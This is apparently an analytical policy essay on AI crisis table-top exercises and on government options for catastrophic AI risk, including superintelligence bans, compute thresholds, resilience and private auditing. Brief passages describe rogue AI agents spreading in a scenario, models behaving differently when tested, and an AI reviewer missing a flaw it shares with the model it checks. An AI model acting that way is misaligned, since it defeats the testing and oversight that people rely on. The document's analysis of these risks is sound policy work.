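The European sessions are better evidence about officials because all the participants were senior officials. RAND Europe ran one session in each country with Britain's AI Security Institute and Mila, a Canadian AI research institute. In each session, 15 to 20 officials played cabinet members. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports the results.

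The crisis concerned FlowGPT, a fictional AI model that criminals were using for large-scale cyberattacks. The players' government had publicly supported and funded its developer. Restraining the company would therefore mean admitting a mistake and damaging a business the country had treated as a strategic asset. Van Evera's theory of why governments avoid evaluating themselves suggests that officials would be slow to act against the company.

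The officials debated whether they faced a national crisis or a routine problem, using time they could have spent responding. No one had decided beforehand how many attacks, or how much damage, would make it a crisis. They had no independent way to assess the model, so they relied on what the developer chose to tell them about its risks. They could not tell which infrastructure to protect first, because national agencies had never assessed how exposed it was to such attacks.

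In the second turn, another developer released an equally capable model that had few safeguards and that anyone could download. This made any influence the government had over FlowGPT's developer much less useful, because criminals could switch to the other model. The officials wanted help from other countries but found international negotiations too slow for the crisis. They also disagreed about whether to share information on the attacks only with close allies or more widely, possibly including adversaries.

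Their suggestions included using public funding and government contracts to get more information from developers. This could have worked with FlowGPT's developer, which took public money, but it would do little about a foreign company that didn't want public money.

### Where the chain broke

The games tested some steps between warning and result much more than others.

| Step | What happened in the games |
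|---|---|
| The analysis is sound | Players could not quickly establish who had attacked, or whether a claim about AGI was true |
| It reaches decision-makers | Players depended on companies for much of their information |
| They believe it | An expert told players what was happening, so this was hardly tested |
| They choose a fitting policy | Players with the same briefing wanted incompatible policies |
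| Agencies carry it out | Players knew of no ready plan for shutting systems down, and no list of what to protect first |
| Errors are noticed and corrected | Players reviewed their advice, but never saw its real effects |

Officials' dependence on companies is the most convincing of these findings, because it appeared in exercises with different players, countries and scenarios. The Robot Insurgency players expected to need AI companies' experts to analyse the agents, and network owners to tell the government what the agents were doing. In Two Moonshots, the company asking for help was also the main source for the claim that it deserved help. The European officials had the same difficulty with FlowGPT.

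Better information would have settled some policy disagreements but not others. Once the Robot Insurgency players learned that AI agents were responsible, every group wanted to cooperate with China. In Two Moonshots, even if a perfect test had shown how capable the company's system was, players could still have disagreed about whether to accept a smaller lead over China for more safety.

### How far to trust the results

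RAND looked for players whose offices dealt with AI or might be affected by it, and for policymakers who had shown an interest in AI. They are probably more willing than most cabinet members to take an AI warning seriously. Several of RAND's donors, including Open Philanthropy and the investor Jaan Tallinn, also fund AI safety work, though RAND says donors have no influence over its findings.

The scenarios also steered the players. Smith and colleagues say they chose to "lean into" the risk of losing control, and in the second turn players were told as fact that rogue agents were responsible. After a real incident, agencies might give officials conflicting explanations, and a company might insist that nothing unusual had happened. So Oliver Habryka's prediction that people would explain away an AI incident could be right even if every player in every game took the danger seriously.

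The games also have no winners. RAND wrote both turns of Robot Insurgency in advance, so the agents had spread by the second turn whatever the players advised in the first. Counting how many of the four groups "failed" therefore would not give a failure rate for governments.

There was also no control group. Researchers could test whether a written plan helps by giving one to a randomly chosen half of the groups and having judges score each group's advice without knowing which groups had the plan. RAND has said that it may give future players a ready-made plan or the ability to identify an attacker quickly. That would be closer to an experiment, but comparisons with the first four sessions would be less reliable because RAND adjusted the scenario between them.

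The notetakers looked for missing capabilities and included ones that players only implied. Almost any group will name something it lacks. Suppose a group from a badly prepared government would ask for a better plan 95% of the time, and a group from a well-prepared one 80% of the time. Someone who thought a government was 50% likely to be badly prepared should raise that only to 54% after hearing the request. A specific gap is much stronger evidence. A well-prepared government would probably have assessed how exposed its power stations were, so the Europeans' lack of such an assessment is more worrying than their wish for better communication. That gap is also easy to check by asking the agencies concerned.

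Players in a game don't have to carry out what they recommend. A player can recommend disconnecting the country's robots, but the government would then need the cooperation of the companies that made and used them, some of them abroad. It might also have to find the money, defend the order in court or wait for an agency to approve it. The European officials wanted independent experts to assess AI models. The American government had such experts in June 2026, but reportedly paid little attention to them when it banned two of Anthropic's models.

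The games may therefore make governments look better than they are. But real department heads would have staff to call and more than two hours to think, so the games may also make governments look worse, and nobody knows which effect is larger.

*Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit* (Cibralic, Predd and Girven, 2026) concludes that governments alone are unlikely to manage the risks of very advanced AI in time, and that companies, insurers and civil society should do more. It draws on five exercises, interviews and other research. Its better arguments are that private firms do most of the frontier work and that the technology changes faster than regulation, neither of which depends on the exercises. The exercises are more useful for showing which information and plans officials would lack when a crisis began.

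### From games to plans

Governments have also held their own exercises, and at least one led to a published guide. In June 2024 the American cybersecurity agency CISA rehearsed an attack on an AI system with other officials, AI companies and security firms. Participants said that such an attack would need a different response from an ordinary hack, according to Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024). SC Media's *Initial AI cyber tabletop exercise spearheaded by CISA* reported that the agency would use the exercise in a guide to working together on AI security incidents. CISA published the guide in January 2025.

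Other exercises are harder to learn from. In July 2026, members of the US House played through a simulated crisis over Taiwan that included cyberattacks, some of them using AI. They had to decide which networks to defend first and how closely to work with the companies that owned them. Defense One's *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game* (2026) explained that reporters had to leave before the game began so that the players could speak candidly. That may have made the game more useful to the members, but outsiders have no results to examine.

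In May 2026, the US Army held an exercise with executives from 14 technology companies. It simulated an enemy AI that kept adapting its attacks, arguably faster than human defenders could respond. Breaking Defense (2026) quotes an Army adviser who asked whether people should be less closely involved in AI decisions during a war than in peacetime. Officials could settle much of that question before a war, so that they don't have to decide how far to trust their own AI while another AI is attacking them.

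A written plan would still need a practical test. The Robot Insurgency players didn't know whether the government could get companies to shut down selected machines. Officials could find out by asking a few companies to switch off some of their robots at an agreed time, then counting how many stopped.

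## Can AI policy be made simple enough for governments to carry out?

If governments often fail to carry out complicated policies, people who worry about AI could ask them for something simpler. A ban on building superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans at every mental task, is the easiest request to state and also the most drastic.

### A ban on superintelligence

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that a superintelligence built with anything like current methods would lead to human extinction. An official who accepts this doesn't need to understand much else about AI to see why nobody should build one.

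*The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports on bills to ban superintelligence in both the United States and Britain. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced another in September 2026, which *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) describes as unlikely to pass Congress. The bill defines superintelligence as a system that exceeds human cognitive ability, or that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. A court would struggle to apply either part of this definition. A model may be far better than people at mathematics and worse at other things, and nobody would want to run a conclusive test of whether it could disempower humanity. The bill would also pause the most advanced development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules, and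 then require federal approval before deployment. It therefore combines a simple ban with an approval system at least as elaborate as the others before Congress.

MIRI's researchers tried to replace the definition with things inspectors can count. Their paper *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) drafts a treaty for the United States and China to lead. The treaty measures computing power in H100s, a common Nvidia AI chip.

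| Activity | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Training a model with up to 10²² operations | Allowed |
| Training with between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| Training with more than 10²⁴ operations | Forbidden |
| Keeping more than 16 H100s' worth of chips together outside a monitored site | Forbidden |
| Research that would make general AI much more capable or much cheaper to train | Monitored or forbidden |

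The limits are deliberately crude. They are so low that nobody has to work out exactly where danger begins. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model already in use, took about four times as much computation as the draft would allow.

That safety margin would shrink as methods improved. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third every year. At that rate, a dangerous model that would take 10²⁶ operations today would take only 10²⁴ in just over four years, and the limit would no longer prevent it. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, provided about two years' worth of progress on its own. The draft therefore restricts research as well as computing, but the restrictions on research are much harder to enforce.

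*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 possible ways to check that countries comply, from whistleblower rewards to AI that reads companies' code. About half of the innovations behind two leading models needed fewer than eight H100s to develop, less than half of what the draft treaty would let anyone keep unmonitored. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every group of chips that small. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a secret project would eventually need more chips and become easier to detect. The threat of prison would also deter people. Scher guesses that research effort would fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level. If it fell to 10% and progress slowed in proportion, the four-year margin would become about 42 years. But if AIs did the research in a secret data centre, it would need few human scientists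 who might report it.

The organisation needed is also large. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes an executive council that decides unanimously, a technical body with several divisions, and American and Chinese inspectors who must both approve each medium-sized training run. As a last resort, members could attack a facility that was building superintelligence. The START treaty on nuclear weapons took nine years of intermittent negotiation, according to *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the book's website. Even when a treaty is in force, governments may not use all of it. No member of the Chemical Weapons Convention has ever used its right to demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member country.

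If Yudkowsky and Soares are wrong, a ban would delay medical and economic progress by years, and governments would have gained new powers over researchers for nothing. If they are right but one country cheats successfully, the ban may only have held back the careful developers. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) object that AI research would almost certainly continue in authoritarian states, and that a treaty banning it has no realistic chance in the near future. MIRI's team agrees that the political will doesn't exist yet and proposes starting with smaller steps, such as a joint promise not to use AI to attack critical infrastructure. Each step would be easier to agree on, but the early ones wouldn't stop anyone from building superintelligence.

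A simpler ban would apply only to making chips. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) suggests that the hardware needed for dangerous AI may not exist yet, in which case halting chip production could delay dangerous AI by decades, even without controls on research. Inspectors would have few places to watch, since Nvidia designs most AI chips and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds. But the ban would also deny new chips to people with harmless uses for them. And it would work only if the world doesn't already have enough chips to build dangerous AI, which becomes less likely as more data centres are built.

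### Thresholds agreed in advance

A less drastic rule would take effect only if AI reached a stated threshold of danger. IFP wants CAISI, the American testing office, to draw up such thresholds with AI companies and outside experts for AI that carries out AI research. If a model crossed one, officials would consider moving computers and staff from that research to safety work or to spreading the use of existing AI. People who disagree about the risk may still agree on such a rule, because those who think AI will never reach the threshold expect the rule never to take effect. It would also save time in a crisis, because officials wouldn't have to argue over whether there was one, as European officials did in RAND's exercises.

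The right threshold depends on how quickly the government can respond. IFP reports that AI's hacking ability doubles roughly every five months. If officials take *m* months to act, they have to start when ability is at 1/2^(*m*/5) of the dangerous level.

| Months officials need | Where the threshold must be, as a share of the dangerous level |
|---|---|
| 1 | 87% |
| 5 | 50% |
| 10 | 25% |
| 20 | 6% |

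A slow government therefore needs a much lower threshold and will interrupt more harmless work. If the test understates models' capabilities by half, officials lose another five months. Scher notes that no test can currently establish the upper limit of what a model can do, so a result below the threshold is weak evidence of safety.

Thresholds also go out of date. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. A few months later, DeepSeek released a leading model after apparently spending less than $6 million on the final training run of its base model. Winter and Bullock would let an agency define the threshold, since an agency can change a regulation faster than a legislature can change a law. But to keep up with AI, the agency might have to skip the usual public comment period, which would give people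 less say.

Someone also has to declare that a model has crossed the threshold, perhaps while its developer stands to lose billions of dollars. A leader who doesn't want to act can always dispute the measurement. Officials who raise a false alarm can let the work resume a few weeks later, but if they miss a real danger, the threshold will have made people feel safer than they are.

### Building options before deciding

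Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock think governments know too little to write strict rules now, but should spend almost without limit on becoming able to write good ones later. They argue that even a 5% chance of some benefit would justify the money spent on a measure. For example, IFP's proposed budget for CAISI is $84 million a year, which would be worth spending if it gave the office about a 1 in 1,200 chance each year of preventing a $100 billion disaster.

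Most of their proposals would require little of companies. The Biden administration proposed a reporting rule, which the government later abandoned, that would have required about five companies to email the government every few months. They also want better protection for whistleblowers. California's SB 53 protects people who report a catastrophic risk only if dealing with such risks is part of their job. Releasing a model as good at hacking as Mythos without warning would probably have been legal, so an employee who reported the plan might not have been reporting a crime. A bill from Senator Chuck Grassley would protect people who report a substantial and specific danger even if nobody has broken a law.

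IFP also raises the option of slowing AI research by international agreement. Today governments could enforce such an agreement only by crude means, such as mass inspections or shutting down data centres. With better methods, they might infer what chips are doing from the power they draw, or rerun a sample of the chips' calculations to see whether the results match. But by some optimistic counts, barely 50 people in the world work on this. IFP proposes a contest in which teams make mock agreements about their own computers, then win prizes for cheating without getting caught or for catching another team that does. Officials would find out which methods fail before a treaty depended on them.

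IFP makes 23 recommendations and gives work to more than a dozen agencies, but most of the measures don't depend on each other. If each had a 40% chance of happening, the country could expect about nine of them, whereas a plan that needed all 23 would almost certainly fail.

The drawback is that options have no effect until somebody uses them. Winter and Bullock deliberately left out wider emergency powers because they had seen in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic how a government could abuse them. Their reason is good, but a government that followed their plan might know that a model was dangerous and have no proper power to stop it quickly. It would have to stretch an old law, as the Commerce Department did with export controls in June 2026. Preparing the options also takes years, so they won't be ready if AI becomes dangerous sooner.

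### Resilience

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor oppose basing policy on probabilities of extinction. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, their overall approach to catastrophic risks is resilience, which means making society harder to damage. They warn that drastic measures based on fear of superintelligence would make things much worse. A hospital that fixes its software and keeps offline copies of its records is safer from criminals, foreign governments and runaway AI agents, so its managers don't have to decide which of these to worry about.

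Their later essay, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, compares this with keeping dangerous models out of people's hands. They think publicly available models are at most a few months behind the best ones, so restrictions would delay access by only months, and one cheaper training method could eliminate even that delay. They point out that for years automated tools have been better than people at finding software flaws, and that defenders used these tools to repair their own systems even though anyone could download them. They admit that earlier changes were painful and that 15-year-olds could at one point bring down major websites.

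Biological risks may be harder to handle with simple policies. Kapoor and Narayanan want companies to screen orders for synthetic DNA and track dangerous materials, because an attacker needs much more than information. IFP supports similar measures but thinks AI will help attackers more than defenders, because attackers mostly lack knowledge, which AI can supply, while defenders need factories and stockpiles, which take much longer to build.

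Resilience needs less agreement about AI than the other policies, but it probably needs the most routine administrative work. The government has to pass laws, find money, get agencies to cooperate, and send useful warnings to thousands of schools, hospitals and power companies. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that the US government "isn't exactly well known for being competent" at this, and suspect that this is why people prefer to restrict AI companies. Resilience does help even when it is only partly carried out. If 3,000 out of 5,000 hospitals protect their systems, those 3,000 are safer whatever the others do, whereas one leaked copy of a dangerous model can undo years of keeping it secret.

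Resilience may not be enough. Scher and colleagues expect at least one new technology to be catastrophically dangerous and too difficult to defend against. In the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, Daniel Kokotajlo and his colleagues reject much of the theory behind Narayanan and Kapoor's essays, including the claim that advanced AI will spread slowly. Someone who agrees with Kokotajlo and his colleagues can still support better hospital security, but anyone who thinks resilience is a sufficient defence has to accept much of Narayanan and Kapoor's theory.

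### Companies, auditors and courts

Some people think governments would do more harm than good and should leave most of the work to others. Winter and Bullock cite the libertarian writer Adam Thierer, who wants "permissionless innovation", in which governments enforce existing laws and help industry agree on voluntary standards. Some history supports his view. The US government once restricted encryption software through export controls and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. It later lifted most of the restrictions, and encryption now protects online banking. Winter and Bullock also think that overregulation of nuclear power has probably caused hundreds of thousands of deaths, because people kept breathing pollution from other fuels, but they point out that hardly anyone takes this as a reason to let private citizens buy nuclear weapons.

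A middle course is to have private bodies do the regulating. Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark have proposed a market of private regulators that the government would license, and Dean Ball has a similar plan. Officials would then have to judge a few regulators instead of every model. Both plans still depend on a government office skilled enough to judge those regulators well.

The threat of being sued can also make companies careful, but it works badly if the harm could exceed the company's value. Suppose a company worth $500 billion has a model with a 1% chance of doing $10 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $100 billion, but the company can't lose more than it is worth, so its own expected loss is $5 billion. It would therefore have no financial reason to spend $20 billion on a precaution that removed the danger, even though the public benefit would far exceed the cost.

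Private standards also can't bind a company that refuses to join. If a private auditor makes a mistake, the government can revoke its licence, but this is little use if the mistake has already caused a catastrophe. Policymakers and the industry may each be relying on the other to manage the risk. In *Won't the situation get better once governments get more involved?*, on their book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares write that policymakers they meet in Washington often think the companies have AI under control, while people in the industry often say that regulation will fix the problem.

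### A more capable state

All of these plans would work better with more competent officials, so some people want to improve the government's expertise and preparation first. IFP proposes that CAISI employ 184 people. Winter and Bullock suggest a reserve corps of private experts whom the government could call on in an emergency. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025), from the think tank CNAS, recommends contingency plans, regular exercises with companies, and a review after each serious incident. It also recommends that officials work out now how they would force companies to share information if voluntary sharing proved inadequate. Plans like these would cost little and would fill some of the gaps that RAND's players found.

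Officials could also use AI themselves. Three administrations in a row have made this a priority, according to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government*. But Vaintrob (2025), in *The AI Adoption Gap*, found that the government was falling behind. Private-sector job advertisements were four times as likely as public-sector ones to involve AI, and the Defense Department had 70–90% of federal AI contracts, leaving little for the civilian agencies that would do much of the regulating. Vaintrob suggests that AI could help these agencies test new models quickly, watch for breaches of export controls, and check whether a proposed law contradicts an existing one.

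Using AI for paperwork would shorten some of the delays that ruin complicated plans. For example, a model might sort thousands of public comments on a regulation in an afternoon. But an office often refuses a request because it has different interests, and faster paperwork won't change those interests.

Moving too slowly is also dangerous, because an agency that puts off using AI may adopt it suddenly in a crisis, with no time for testing and little power to bargain with the few companies that sell the best models. Vaintrob thinks gradual adoption is much safer, and recommends preparing emergency teams of AI experts in case the rush happens anyway. Vaintrob also recommends private or foreign backups for important functions, in case the federal government becomes largely ineffective. But early adoption can make officials too comfortable with AI, and other countries may see it as a reason to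 race.

The government would also be relying on the kind of system it is supposed to check. Suppose an AI reviewer catches 90% of dangerous flaws in new models, and human testers catch 60%. If their mistakes are independent, together they catch 96%. But if the reviewer comes from the same company as the new model, and both have the same hidden flaw, the reviewer may miss it every time. Detection then depends on the human testers, who have a 60% chance of catching the flaw, or less if the government let some of them go because the reviewer seemed good enough. Using AI reviewers from several companies would help, as would keeping enough staff to test models without them.

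A government that is better at using AI could also do more harm with it. Winter and Bullock suggest allowing officials to use only AI systems that reliably refuse illegal orders. That would also require good tests, since some models behave differently when tested.

### What simplicity costs

| Policy | Who has to act | Need for a correct theory | Can a mistake be reversed? | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
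| Ban on superintelligence | Every country that could build it | High for the decision, lower for the exact limits | The ban can, but not the lost years or a successful secret project | Slow, probably years of negotiation |
| Thresholds | Testers, companies and an agency that can intervene | High, especially about what to measure | A false alarm can, a missed danger perhaps not | Fast once in place |
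| Building options | A dozen or more agencies, mostly separately | Low | Yes, at the cost of some money | Years to build, then faster |
| Resilience | Thousands of organisations | Low to start, higher to rely on it alone | Usually | Gradual |
| Companies, auditors and courts | Companies, auditors, judges and a licensing office | Low for officials, high for companies | Rules can, a catastrophe can't | Can start now, but courts are slow |
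| State capacity | Congress and several agencies | Low | Mostly, though dependence on AI may be hard to undo | Years |

These ratings are rough, but no policy does well in every column. A policymaker can simplify a rule by forbidding more than is dangerous, as a halt to chip production would, or by aiming at less, as the rule about sending emails does. The email rule is very easy to follow but wouldn't stop a dangerous model by itself. To stop only the dangerous models, the government needs good measurements, and that need is what makes thresholds hard to carry out.

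Whether an elaborate policy is better than a simple one depends on how likely the elaborate one is to work. Suppose an elaborate policy would remove 80% of a risk but has a 20% chance of success, and a simple one would remove 30% but has a 70% chance. On average, the elaborate policy removes 16% of the risk and the simple one 21%. The elaborate policy would be better if its chance of success rose above about 26%, so a modest improvement in the government's ability could change which policy is better.

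A government can also combine these policies, and some make others easier. IFP points out that a more resilient society could tolerate more capable AI before having to slow research down. The government could then set its threshold higher and interrupt harmless work less often. Trained testers would make the threshold more reliable, and better verification would make an international agreement less intrusive.

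The calculation assumes that a failed policy leaves the risk unchanged. That is roughly true of a reporting rule or a hospital security programme. But a ban that only careful countries obeyed could be worse than no ban, because it would leave the least careful developers in the lead.
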